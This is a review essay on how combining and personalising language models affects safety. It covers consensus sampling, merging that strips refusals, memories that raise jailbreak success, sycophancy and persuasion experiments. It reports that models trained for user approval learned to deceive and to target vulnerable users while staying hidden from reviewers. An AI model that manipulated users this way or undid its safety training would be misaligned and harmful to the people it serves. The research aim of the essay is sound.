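Models can be combined in a way that stays close to the safest of them. In consensus sampling, a method by Kalai and colleagues, the developer states the number s of the k models that are safe, without having to know which ones. The software picks a model at random to write an answer, then computes how likely each of the k models was to write it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer. The probability of harm is at most R times the average probability of harm for the s safest models.

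In Ana's example, with one model assumed safe and one attempt allowed, the method gives the harmful advice 9% of the time, each recipe 1% of the time, and no answer 89% of the time. If it had to keep trying until it accepted something, it would give the harmful advice 82% of the time, so the guarantee depends entirely on the option of giving no answer.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. A plain mixture would return a compromised image a third of the time. With up to four attempts, consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials and always found an acceptable image. The test was small, and language is harder because two good models may assign very different probabilities to the same long answer. Personalisation makes this worse because developers tune preference models to differ, so a personalised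 assistant built this way might return no answer most of the time.

The guarantee is also limited to harms that consist of an unsafe output. Kalai and colleagues explicitly exclude harms to society and harms that build up over several interactions.

### Filters and scorers that make mistakes

A company could instead add a fixed safety filter to a combined system. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied what happens when a reward model chooses among the answers that pass such a filter. They used 714 prompts from standard safety tests, with up to 256 candidate answers each. A separate classifier judged whether the chosen answer was really safe.

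Of the answers that passed the filter, 9.1% were unsafe with one candidate per prompt and 13.4% with 256. The unsafe share fell to 6.8% when Wachi and colleagues used a different reward model with the same candidates and filter. In most of the failures, a safe answer was available but the reward model gave an unsafe one a higher score.

Personalising the weights changes how the system ranks answers, so a filter that works well with one user's weights may let more harm through with another's. Wachi and colleagues also prove that a low error rate does not guarantee safe answers. Suppose 1% of all candidates are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The system will then choose an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% with 500.

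Wachi and colleagues' results apply to complete answers that a model writes independently of each other. Methods that steer the text as it is being written might amplify the filter's mistakes more, but they did not measure this. They showed that limiting how strongly the system favours high scores also limits the amplification. This limit cannot remove unsafe answers that have already passed the filter, and with the second reward model it produced slightly more unsafe answers than taking the highest-scoring answer did (8.7% against 6.8%).

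A reward model's standards can also change without further training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a reward model that infers what a user prefers from example choices given as input. This is useful for personalisation, and the model's accuracy on a general benchmark rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. But when the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers, the model chose such answers in up to 89% of new comparisons. Conventional reward models did not shift, because their standards are fixed after training.

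Hong and colleagues present this result as evidence that the model is flexible. The result also makes it hard to say which risks are "inherent" (the impact statement's word) in a preference model, because the same reward model can favour honest answers for one user and dishonest ones for another. A test with one set of examples does little to predict how the model will behave with another.

But building a score from several parts can also make it more reliable. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate answers on 13 readable features, such as factuality and relevance, then fitted a weight for each feature to human choices. An ordinary reward model can learn accidental patterns in its training data, and a system that searches for high scores will exploit them. The combined score had less capacity to learn such patterns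 because it had only 14 numbers to fit, including one for length.

To test this, Go and colleagues trained two copies of each kind of scorer on separate data and used one copy to pick the best of up to 256 answers. The two composed scorers' ratings of the chosen answers stayed much closer than those of the two ordinary scorers. In a separate comparison, a language model judge preferred the composed scorer's choices to random answers 74% of the time, against 59% for an ordinary scorer built on the same model. These results concern helpfulness and consistency, but they show that composition does not always magnify its parts' errors. They also support using readable features, which a developer can inspect one at a time.

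### Tests of merged models

More direct evidence on safety comes from model merging, a related technique that combines the models' parameters instead of their probabilities. No simple inequality like the one for mixtures holds for parameters, so the effects of merging have to be found by experiment.

Ma, Shi and colleagues tested 120 merged models with 400 harmful requests each and measured the attack success rate, the share of those requests that a model answers instead of refusing. To make the merged models, they started from three chat models and added either a harmless skill in mathematics or the changes from a model whose makers had removed its refusals.

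| Starting model | Attack success rate before merging | After adding the maths skill | After adding the changes that remove refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | Lower, down to 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | Lower, down to 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama comes mostly from an error in how the judges scored copyright requests. The rise in Mistral suggests that even a harmless addition can weaken a model whose safety training was already weak. The choice among four merging methods made little difference.

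However, these figures compare each merged model with its starting model, not with the riskier of its two parts. In the simplest method, adding the whole maths skill reproduces the maths model. That model may have lost some of its safety during training, in which case merging passed on a risk that one part already had. The test also relied on fixed requests, a weak check of safety. Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe on them, but Qwen and its merged versions were much more vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

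A merged model can be more harmful than any of its parts. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), merging models that had been deliberately manipulated but had each passed safety tests raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%. The paper does not show how often this happens by accident. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), warns of "emergent unsafe behaviors not present in constituent models" and adds that nobody can test every possible input. It also describes a parallel to negative weights, in which subtracting the parameter changes from safety training can make a model unsafe again.

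*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues the opposite, in terms similar to those of the disputed impact statement. It studies merges between a chat model and the raw model it was made from. As the raw model's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the raw model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that merging adds no "net-new risk", because anyone can already download the raw model, and that every such merge is at least as safe as the raw model.

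The measurements support this claim only for the two model families and two tests in question, and public access to the raw model does not prove it in general. The argument also compares the combination with its least safe part, but a company that replaces a chat model with a merged one exposes its customers to more toxic text, regardless of which other models are available to download.

These experiments show that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. However, none of them tested combining models' probabilities during decoding, where the effect could be much larger or smaller.

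### Cheap combinations that nobody reviews

Composition is easy and inexpensive, which counts against the claim that it gives nobody new abilities. This applies to harmful behaviour too. To reverse a model's safety training, someone once had to collect suitable data and pay for a training run. With composition, they may only need to take a safety-tuned model and subtract the weight changes that safety tuning made.

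Combining models also removes an occasion for review. A developer can test a trained model before releasing it, but a combination exists only while the software is writing, and the weighting of its parts may differ for every user. Shi and colleagues note that even a few objectives allow infinitely many weightings. They tried three in their experiment with ready-made models.

A developer could test a grid of weightings. With ten traits and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 combinations, even without negative weights. Testing each combination on 400 harmful requests would require about 37 million answers. At 1.2 seconds per answer, the speed that Chen and colleagues measured with only two preference models, this would take one machine about 17 months. A large company could spread the work over many machines, but a small one probably could not afford to. For a true mixture, the developer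 would need to test only the ten parts.

Reviewing what users ask for is also harder. A company that trains models for customers can check the data they send for harmful material. Weights of 5 and −4 contain no such material and are dangerous only when applied to particular models. A hosted service could forbid negative weights on safety-tuned models, which would inconvenience ordinary users very little, but nobody could enforce such a rule on downloaded models.

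## Does personalisation make a model less safe in tests?

Personalisation usually makes a model less safe in tests, but the size of the effect varies with the model, the personal information and the baseline, and some personal facts make answers safer. The main tests covered models trained on one person's preferences and assistants with personal facts in their prompts. None covered combining preference models during decoding.

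### Training on one person's preferences

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of predicting which of two answers a particular user would prefer, on three datasets. TL;DR contains the choices of five people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. P-SOUPS has simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. In Personal-LLM, eight reward models stand in for eight users.

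To look for side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on these choices. They then ran RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher, so guessing would get about 50%. The table compares a shared model, trained on all users' choices, with individual models, each trained on one user's choices.

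| Dataset | Pairs with any disagreement between users | Safety: shared model | Safety: individual models | Reasoning: shared model | Reasoning: individual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | – | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| TL;DR | 49% | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |

Dong and colleagues report that personalisation reduced safety by up to 20%. The largest drop among the individual models was smaller, from 92% to 82%. A shared model that also received each user's ID fell to 70% on P-SOUPS, but it predicted users' choices no better than chance, so it was not effectively personalised.

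The more users disagree, the more an individual model has to learn beyond what a general one has already learned. If all users prefer the same summary, ordinary training captures that preference. On TL;DR, where users mostly agreed, the individual models kept their safety and reasoning scores. On P-SOUPS, each model had to learn preferences that other users rejected, which probably changed it more and undid some of its earlier training.

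However, the shared model lost even more safety, 22 points. It had to learn from contradictory choices and predicted only 49% of them correctly, so the loss brought no benefit. The damage seems to come from training on contested preferences, and giving each user a separate model reduced it. Personalising therefore adds risk for a company that would otherwise leave its reward model alone, but produces safer models for one that would otherwise train on the pooled choices. As its supporters hope, personalising also served the most unusual user better. On Personal-LLM, the shared model predicted 35% of that user's choices correctly, while the user's own model predicted 71%.

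These reward models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. A lower score on RewardBench means a model is worse at recognising a safe answer. The score does not measure how often an assistant tuned with that model would help with something dangerous. The detailed safety results cover only three of the eight methods, and two of the three datasets are synthetic.

### Harmful requests and harmless memories

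Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with memory more directly in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. They gave 750 harmful requests, mostly from existing safety tests, to assistants built from five language models and five memory systems. The memories came from ten invented users' conversations about their routines, hobbies, work and plans, and contained nothing harmful. The memory system retrieved three memories for each request. A version without memory received the same requests and general instructions.

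An automatic judge counted an answer as a successful attack if it accepted the harmful premise and supplied usable details. The judge agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of 160 sampled answers.

| Model | Attack success rate without memory | With memory, across five memory systems | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 69–102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 16–28% |
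| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 69–112% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 62–158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 138–244% |

The average rate rose in all 25 combinations. The relative increases exaggerate the differences between the models, because GPT-4o-mini had the smallest relative increase partly as a result of starting from the highest rate. The increases range from 4 to 22 percentage points. Some categories changed far more than the average. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of requests about self-harm without memory and 20% to 40% with it.

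Guo and colleagues call the mechanism "intent legitimation". A true and harmless fact about the user makes a request that the model would otherwise refuse seem innocent. If Ana's assistant has stored the fact that she works nights on a hospital ward, it may treat a dangerous question about medicines as a professional one. Nobody has to trick the model or plant false memories, so the failure could occur in ordinary use.

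If this explanation is right, the effect should depend on the topic of the memories. To test this, Guo and colleagues added conversations on one of five themes, such as money trouble, illness or loneliness, and repeated the same requests. Attack success rates rose mainly where the theme matched the request and stayed level or fell elsewhere. With GPT-4o and one of the memory systems, the average over all categories hardly changed (28.6% before the extra conversations and 29.2% after). These results count against the simpler explanation that any extra text distracts a model from its safety training. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the rises by theme are measured against the assistant without memory, not the same assistant before the extra conversations.

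Attacks also succeeded more often when the model had more personal information. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini rose from 25% to 31% with one memory system, and from 26% to 32% with another, when the model received ten memories instead of one. A larger selection is more likely to include a memory that fits the request. Adding a description of the user's character to three memories raised the rate by six to seven percentage points. Mem0, which stores more abstract memories, had the smallest increase with four of the five models, so less detailed memories may be safer.

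Guo and colleagues also identified the direction in Qwen3-8B's internal activity that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They found that memories shifted harmful requests towards the harmless side. Everyday text on any topic might cause such a shift, so this is weaker evidence than the match of topics.

In a harder version of the test, a language model rewrote harmful requests to suit each user's life. Qwen3-235B answered 11% of these without memory and 29% with a system called MemOS. That second rate ranged from 16% for a user who mostly discussed daily routines to 41% for a bereaved user who leaned on the assistant emotionally. Guo and colleagues infer that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk. This conclusion is tentative because there were only ten users, and the bereaved user's requests may have been easier to answer, since GPT-4o-mini answered them more often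 than anyone else's even without memory.

The proposed remedy has the assistant check, before answering, for memories that could make the request seem acceptable. The assistant keeps these memories but adds a short reminder that personal information does not excuse a harmful request. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the attack success rate from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU and from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-Mem. With MemOS and MemU, the assistant remained about as good at answering questions about past conversations, but with A-Mem its score fell by at least 19%.

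Two of these rates are lower than GPT-4o-mini's 23.1% with no memory, so the reminder must do more than cancel the effect of the memories. This is unsurprising, since it also tells the model to refuse unsafe requests. The reminder could help developers, but its success does not prove that intent legitimation caused the whole increase.

Each request was made on its own, whereas real users can rephrase and persist. The models are also no longer recent (GPT-4o dates from 2024). Finally, the requests range from plainly criminal ones to questions that call for medical or financial advice. Knowing the user might improve that advice, but a judge looking for harm in the answer itself would miss the improvement.

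### Irrelevant details, fewer options and more agreement

Personalisation can also make an assistant worse at answering innocent questions. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* measures this with PRISK, a test of 3,000 cases, on 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (both released in 2026). Each model answered with no personal information, with a profile of ten attributes (such as age, job, health and a stated preference), with retrieved memories, and with both the profile and the memories. The table gives average scores, where 100 is best.

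| What the score measures | No personal information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Share of useful options mentioned | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Staying neutral when the user has an opinion | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

With both kinds of information, the scores fell by 46, 42 and 62 points. The profile caused most of the harm. Memories alone rarely led models to mention irrelevant details, but they narrowed the advice.

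Some of the irrelevant details were merely odd, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 explained an economics term to a retired police officer by comparing it with crime statistics. The narrowing of answers is more troubling because users cannot see what an answer omits. On a question about extra income, young users heard more about online surveys and small digital tasks, women heard more about selling crafts, and people in poor health heard less about consulting.

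Sycophancy was the most widespread of the three faults. GPT-5.4 was much better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at leaving out irrelevant details (86 against 34 with both kinds of information), but both scored low on neutrality (20.5 and 12.4). To confirm that the user's opinion was responsible, the researchers reversed the preference stated in the profile, and 94.8% of the answers reversed too.

Asking a model to consider first whether it needed the personal information fixed only the most superficial fault, the inclusion of irrelevant details. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out such details rose from 15.6 to 91, but its share of useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9, compared with 83 when it had no personal information. GPT-5.4-mini's neutrality score rose from 20.3 to 48, compared with 99.5 without personal information.

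PRISK may exaggerate the problem because it attaches the profile to the user's own message, so a model could reasonably assume that the user wanted it taken into account. Few real profiles are also as complete. Human raters found the personalised answers about as useful as the others. On the questions that test neutrality, average usefulness was 3.9 out of 5 without personal information and 3.8 with both kinds of personal information. Some of the changes may therefore be harmless, but the ratings also suggest that a company relying on user satisfaction would not notice a loss of neutrality.

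*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put the memories in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Many commercial assistants do the same. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases, and the median model sided with a user's stored beliefs in about 97%. GPT-5.2 did best, at 4% and 59%.

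Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause failures, and counted a case as failed if one answer in three was bad, so their figures don't estimate how often such failures happen in daily use. But when they swapped memories at random between cases as a control, irrelevant use became 2 to 12 times rarer, which shows that the particular memories matter.

Giving the model fewer memories can help, but it can also withhold memories the model needs. A strict filter that passed on only memories closely resembling the question reduced irrelevant use of memories from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. However, it also raised the assistants' failure rate from 20% to 97% in cases that needed a memory. When a language model chose the memories instead, irrelevant use fell to 31% but sycophancy hardly changed. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via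 Structured Memory* (2026) keeps all the memories but reorganises them to discourage unintended use, and finds that this method can be combined with protective instructions.

### When personal facts make answers safer

An assistant that knows nothing about its user can also give dangerous advice. Skipping dinner is harmless for most people but could be dangerous for Ana if she took insulin. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduced a test for risks that depend on who is asking, and found that the models of the time did not properly account for them.

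In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much personal facts help. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. People with professional experience in these fields had written profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, taking account of problems such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for the person in the profile.

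The same answers scored about 5 (safe) for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to the question, the models adapted their advice and the score rose to almost 4. The result was similar whether they chose the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they were most likely to mention, since the two lists largely overlapped.

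The improvement is modest, and no experts checked the ratings. Kempermann and colleagues also did not test memory features, in which the system, not the user, decides what to bring up. But the result shows that safety tests that ignore the user would give the unadapted advice a good score and might fail to detect the benefit of adapting it.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports larger gains for eight models that answer questions about images. All eight scored higher on all five measures of personalised safety when given the user's background. Part of this gain comes from the scoring method, because one measure is how well the answer fits the user, and a model can hardly do well on that without information about the user.

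These findings are compatible with the rise in harmful answers that Guo and colleagues measured. In both cases a personal fact changes how the model understands a request. This helps when the right answer depends on the person, as with diet or debt, but does harm when the model should refuse everybody, because a personal fact can then only make the request seem justified. An assistant could reasonably use memories to become more careful but never to relax a refusal, though it would then sometimes refuse a professional with a legitimate reason to ask.

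### What carries over to decoding-time composition

The results of Dong and colleagues are relevant to the individual models in a composed system. Chen and colleagues tuned their preference models on personality and role-play data, and role-play training can itself weaken safety. If those models became less safe, the combined model could too. But composition lets a developer train each model on one consistent preference, and in Dong and colleagues' tests, consistent preferences harmed safety less than contradictory ones.

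Intent legitimation needs a fact that the model can read. A weight of 0.6 for brevity doesn't suggest an innocent reason for a dangerous request, so a system that receives only weights should avoid this failure. Some decoding-time methods receive more than weights, however. The reward model in PAD reads a description of the user's preferences, and a preference for "expert" answers might suggest a professional reason for asking. A company that added composition to an existing assistant would probably also keep the assistant's memory, which could contain such facts.

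Sycophancy could arise without any stored facts. If Ana tends to choose answers that agree with her, a method that infers weights from her choices, as Drift does, could learn to reward agreement. This depends on which traits the developer gives the method to weigh. Including "flattering" makes sycophancy easy to learn, but the developer could leave that trait out.

Research on the safety of decoding has mostly concerned how to limit harm while maximising reward or user preference. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) points out that the designers of earlier reward-guided methods aimed for high reward without considering safety, and measures how often several of these methods keep harm below a set limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) warns that maximising user preference does not reliably prevent harmful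 text, and proposes decoding under a safety constraint. Both papers support adding an explicit safety requirement to a composed system, but neither compares a personalised system with its parts.

Work on personalised combinations tends to measure how well they match the user. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) represent each user's taste as a weighted sum of shared reward functions, which is close to the reward side of composition. Their five research questions cover accuracy, consistency across users, the method's components, adaptation to new users and efficiency, but not safety. On PRISM, the collection of real people's choices, their best version predicted 65.3% of preferences, against 64.4% for a single model that treats everyone alike. Even a slight loss of safety could outweigh a gain that small.

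## Can a personalised assistant manipulate its user?

In most of the tests so far, assistants failed by giving in to their users too easily, but an assistant might also steer its user. Experiments give only weak support to the usual fear that a model with a detailed profile will find the one argument a particular person cannot resist. There is better evidence that a model trained on users' approval can learn which users to exploit, and that an assistant can serve somebody who pays for influence.

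### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

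Fitting an argument to a person is not manipulative in itself. Suppose a meal delivery company wants to sell to Ana, and her assistant knows that she works nights. The assistant could tell her what a meal costs and how much time she would save before a shift. It could also wait until she mentions a bad night, then suggest that her colleagues have noticed how tired she looks. Both approaches use the fact that she works nights, but the first helps her decide, while the second works by making her anxious.

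On this account, a manipulative attempt wrongs its target even if it fails. It leads to a bad outcome only if the person gives in and is worse off as a result. The EU's AI Act is narrower and bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Most experiments measure how much people change their minds, but not whether a good argument or a trick persuaded them.

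### Arguments fitted to a profile

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which 820 people held short debates with either a human or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, one debater received basic facts about the other, such as age, gender and political affiliation. People whose GPT-4 opponent had these facts had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated humans. This is an increase in odds, not probability, so if half of the people who debated humans had moved, about 65% of the GPT-4 group would have.

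This comparison replaces a human with GPT-4 and also adds the personal facts, so isolating the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. A review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), notes that GPT-4 without the facts did not significantly outperform humans, and takes this as a sign that personalisation was crucial. This inference is weak because, with 820 people spread over four conditions, GPT-4 could have had a real advantage without the facts and still missed statistical significance.

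Studies often find little difference in persuasiveness between tailored and untailored AI arguments. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises a large 2025 study of political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and others, in which models adapted their arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes. The researchers tested prompt instructions, further training and personalised reward models, the last of which come closest to composition. Personalisation had a small effect compared with changing the model's general training or rhetorical strategy. Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had already reported no effect from personalisation in 2024, according to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of donation appeals.

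However, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others in which ChatGPT matched messages to people's personality or political ideology. People found the matched messages more persuasive than unmatched ones, and the matched messages had more influence on how much they would pay or donate.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed, including what they compared tailored messages with. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) observes that the large studies with small effects compared tailoring with strong generic prompts, and *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) calls the evidence on that comparison mixed. If the generic message already contains the best arguments, tailoring it to a user's profile adds little.

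The accuracy of the profile also matters. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, probably because the writers and recipients were better matched in that one. Appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so a persuader with a poor profile would do better to use a generic appeal.

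People are bad at judging what persuades them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with a GPT-5 model set up to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against. People rated a model that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but changed their opinion more after talking to one that disagreed. Matching the model's personality to theirs affected neither result. Some of the opinion change may be an artefact, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the study had no control group without a conversation to measure this effect. Even so, researchers who measure persuasion by how convincing people find a message may conclude that tailoring works when it doesn't change anyone's opinion.

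The evidence is also thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised the messages. A few demographic facts are a poor substitute for the information an assistant gathers in a year of conversations. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues came somewhat closer to those conditions, with 992 people who sought relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's assistant had no information about them, the second group's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third group's had their answers to a long survey. Several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, but personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed.

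### Persuasion without a profile

A language model can be very persuasive without a profile of its user. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with debating champions, professional canvassers and the winners of a persuasion tournament, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political topics, the models were told to supply information.

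In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 after a text conversation about it. Elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

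The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell how accurate a persuader was, since the share of its claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that it had lied.

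It is hard to say whether this meets the definition of manipulation. Offering claims as evidence looks like rational persuasion, but nobody can check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, and the false ones misrepresent the facts whether or not anyone intended it.

In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, likewise found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. If the base model is already this persuasive, tailoring adds little risk by comparison, which supports the disputed impact statement on this point. Some personal settings might even protect users. Ana's preference for short answers, for example, would leave her assistant less room for claims, whereas a weight on "detailed" could make an assistant more persuasive.

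The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

All these experiments put people into a conversation meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied an assistant that tried to persuade people while they used it for other things. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states. They asked people who already used an assistant to bring a summary of their preferences from it, so that the new chatbot had some information about them from the start.

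After four weeks of ordinary use, some people's chatbots began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. These chatbots had instructions to raise the subject only when the conversation gave a natural opening. Other people kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of those people had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would change support by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on that measure the covert argument may have had no effect.

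The covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it, even after Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because even among people who encountered the argument because of the instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. This may be because the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 with the open chatbot. Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

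These results are evidence against the idea that a familiar assistant can substantially change its user's politics without the user noticing. But familiarity and imported preferences were the same in every group, so the experiment does not measure the effect of personalisation. Velez and colleagues also changed only the model's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade.

One proposal for detecting covert persuasion is for outside auditors to send a chatbot the same questions over time and watch for a political shift in its answers. Personalisation would make this harder, because when answers differ between users for legitimate reasons, an auditor has to work out what an honest assistant would have told each user.

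### A direct test of manipulation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasion. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. A third then read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. The rest talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but with instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

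The table shows how many people switched sides, among those who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Subject | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Some people also acted on their new views. In the finance experiment, 60% and 62% of people put a real bonus into their chosen strategy after talking to the two models, compared with 52% after the cards. Donations to a policy campaign did not rise significantly.

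In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model given no such instruction. There was no significant difference in how many people switched, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. This fits the explanation that information accounts for most of the persuasion, although in the health conversations only the model told to manipulate outperformed the cards.

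The tactic counts are rough, because another language model did the counting and it agreed with human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. The control is also weak. People who talked to a model had at least five exchanges with it, while the control group read a few short cards, so some of the difference may come from discussing the subject at greater length.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues leave "highly personalised, subliminal techniques to exploit vulnerable populations" to future work, along with companionship and romance. Their results therefore apply to a model with no prior knowledge of its user, and the kind of manipulation that most worries critics of personalisation remains untested.

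### Learning whom to exploit

A model can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to do so through manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

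Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer earns a thumbs-up 70% of the time from all users, while a manipulative one earns it 95% of the time from the vulnerable 2% and only 20% of the time from the rest. A model would then earn the most thumbs-ups by manipulating only the vulnerable users and answering everyone else honestly.

- Honesty with everyone earns approval 70% of the time.
- Manipulating everyone earns it 21.5% of the time.
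- Manipulating only the vulnerable users earns it 70.5% of the time.

A model that cannot tell its users apart does best by being honest with all of them. Information about users lets it manipulate only the vulnerable ones and stay honest with the rest, and training favours this even though the gain is only half a percentage point. The manipulation is also easy to miss, because a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

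Williams and Carroll worked with simulated users, so their results show that training for approval can produce targeted manipulation, but don't measure how often this happens in products. They are also wary of two obvious remedies: continuing safety training alongside the training for approval, and using a second model to filter out bad answers.

Composition with fixed weights cannot learn in this way, because nothing in it responds to approval. But methods such as Drift fit the weights to a user's choices, so they learn separately for each person. In the example, a vulnerable user's feedback favours manipulation by 95 to 70, and there is no feedback from other users to outweigh it. The system doesn't have to identify vulnerable users, because each one's feedback trains it directly.

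Drift has some protection against manipulation. It can only reweight its named attributes, so it cannot learn a tactic that nobody listed, whereas a model trained on approval can. A developer could also read the weights to look for users whose assistants have become unusually "emotional".

### When the assistant works for someone else

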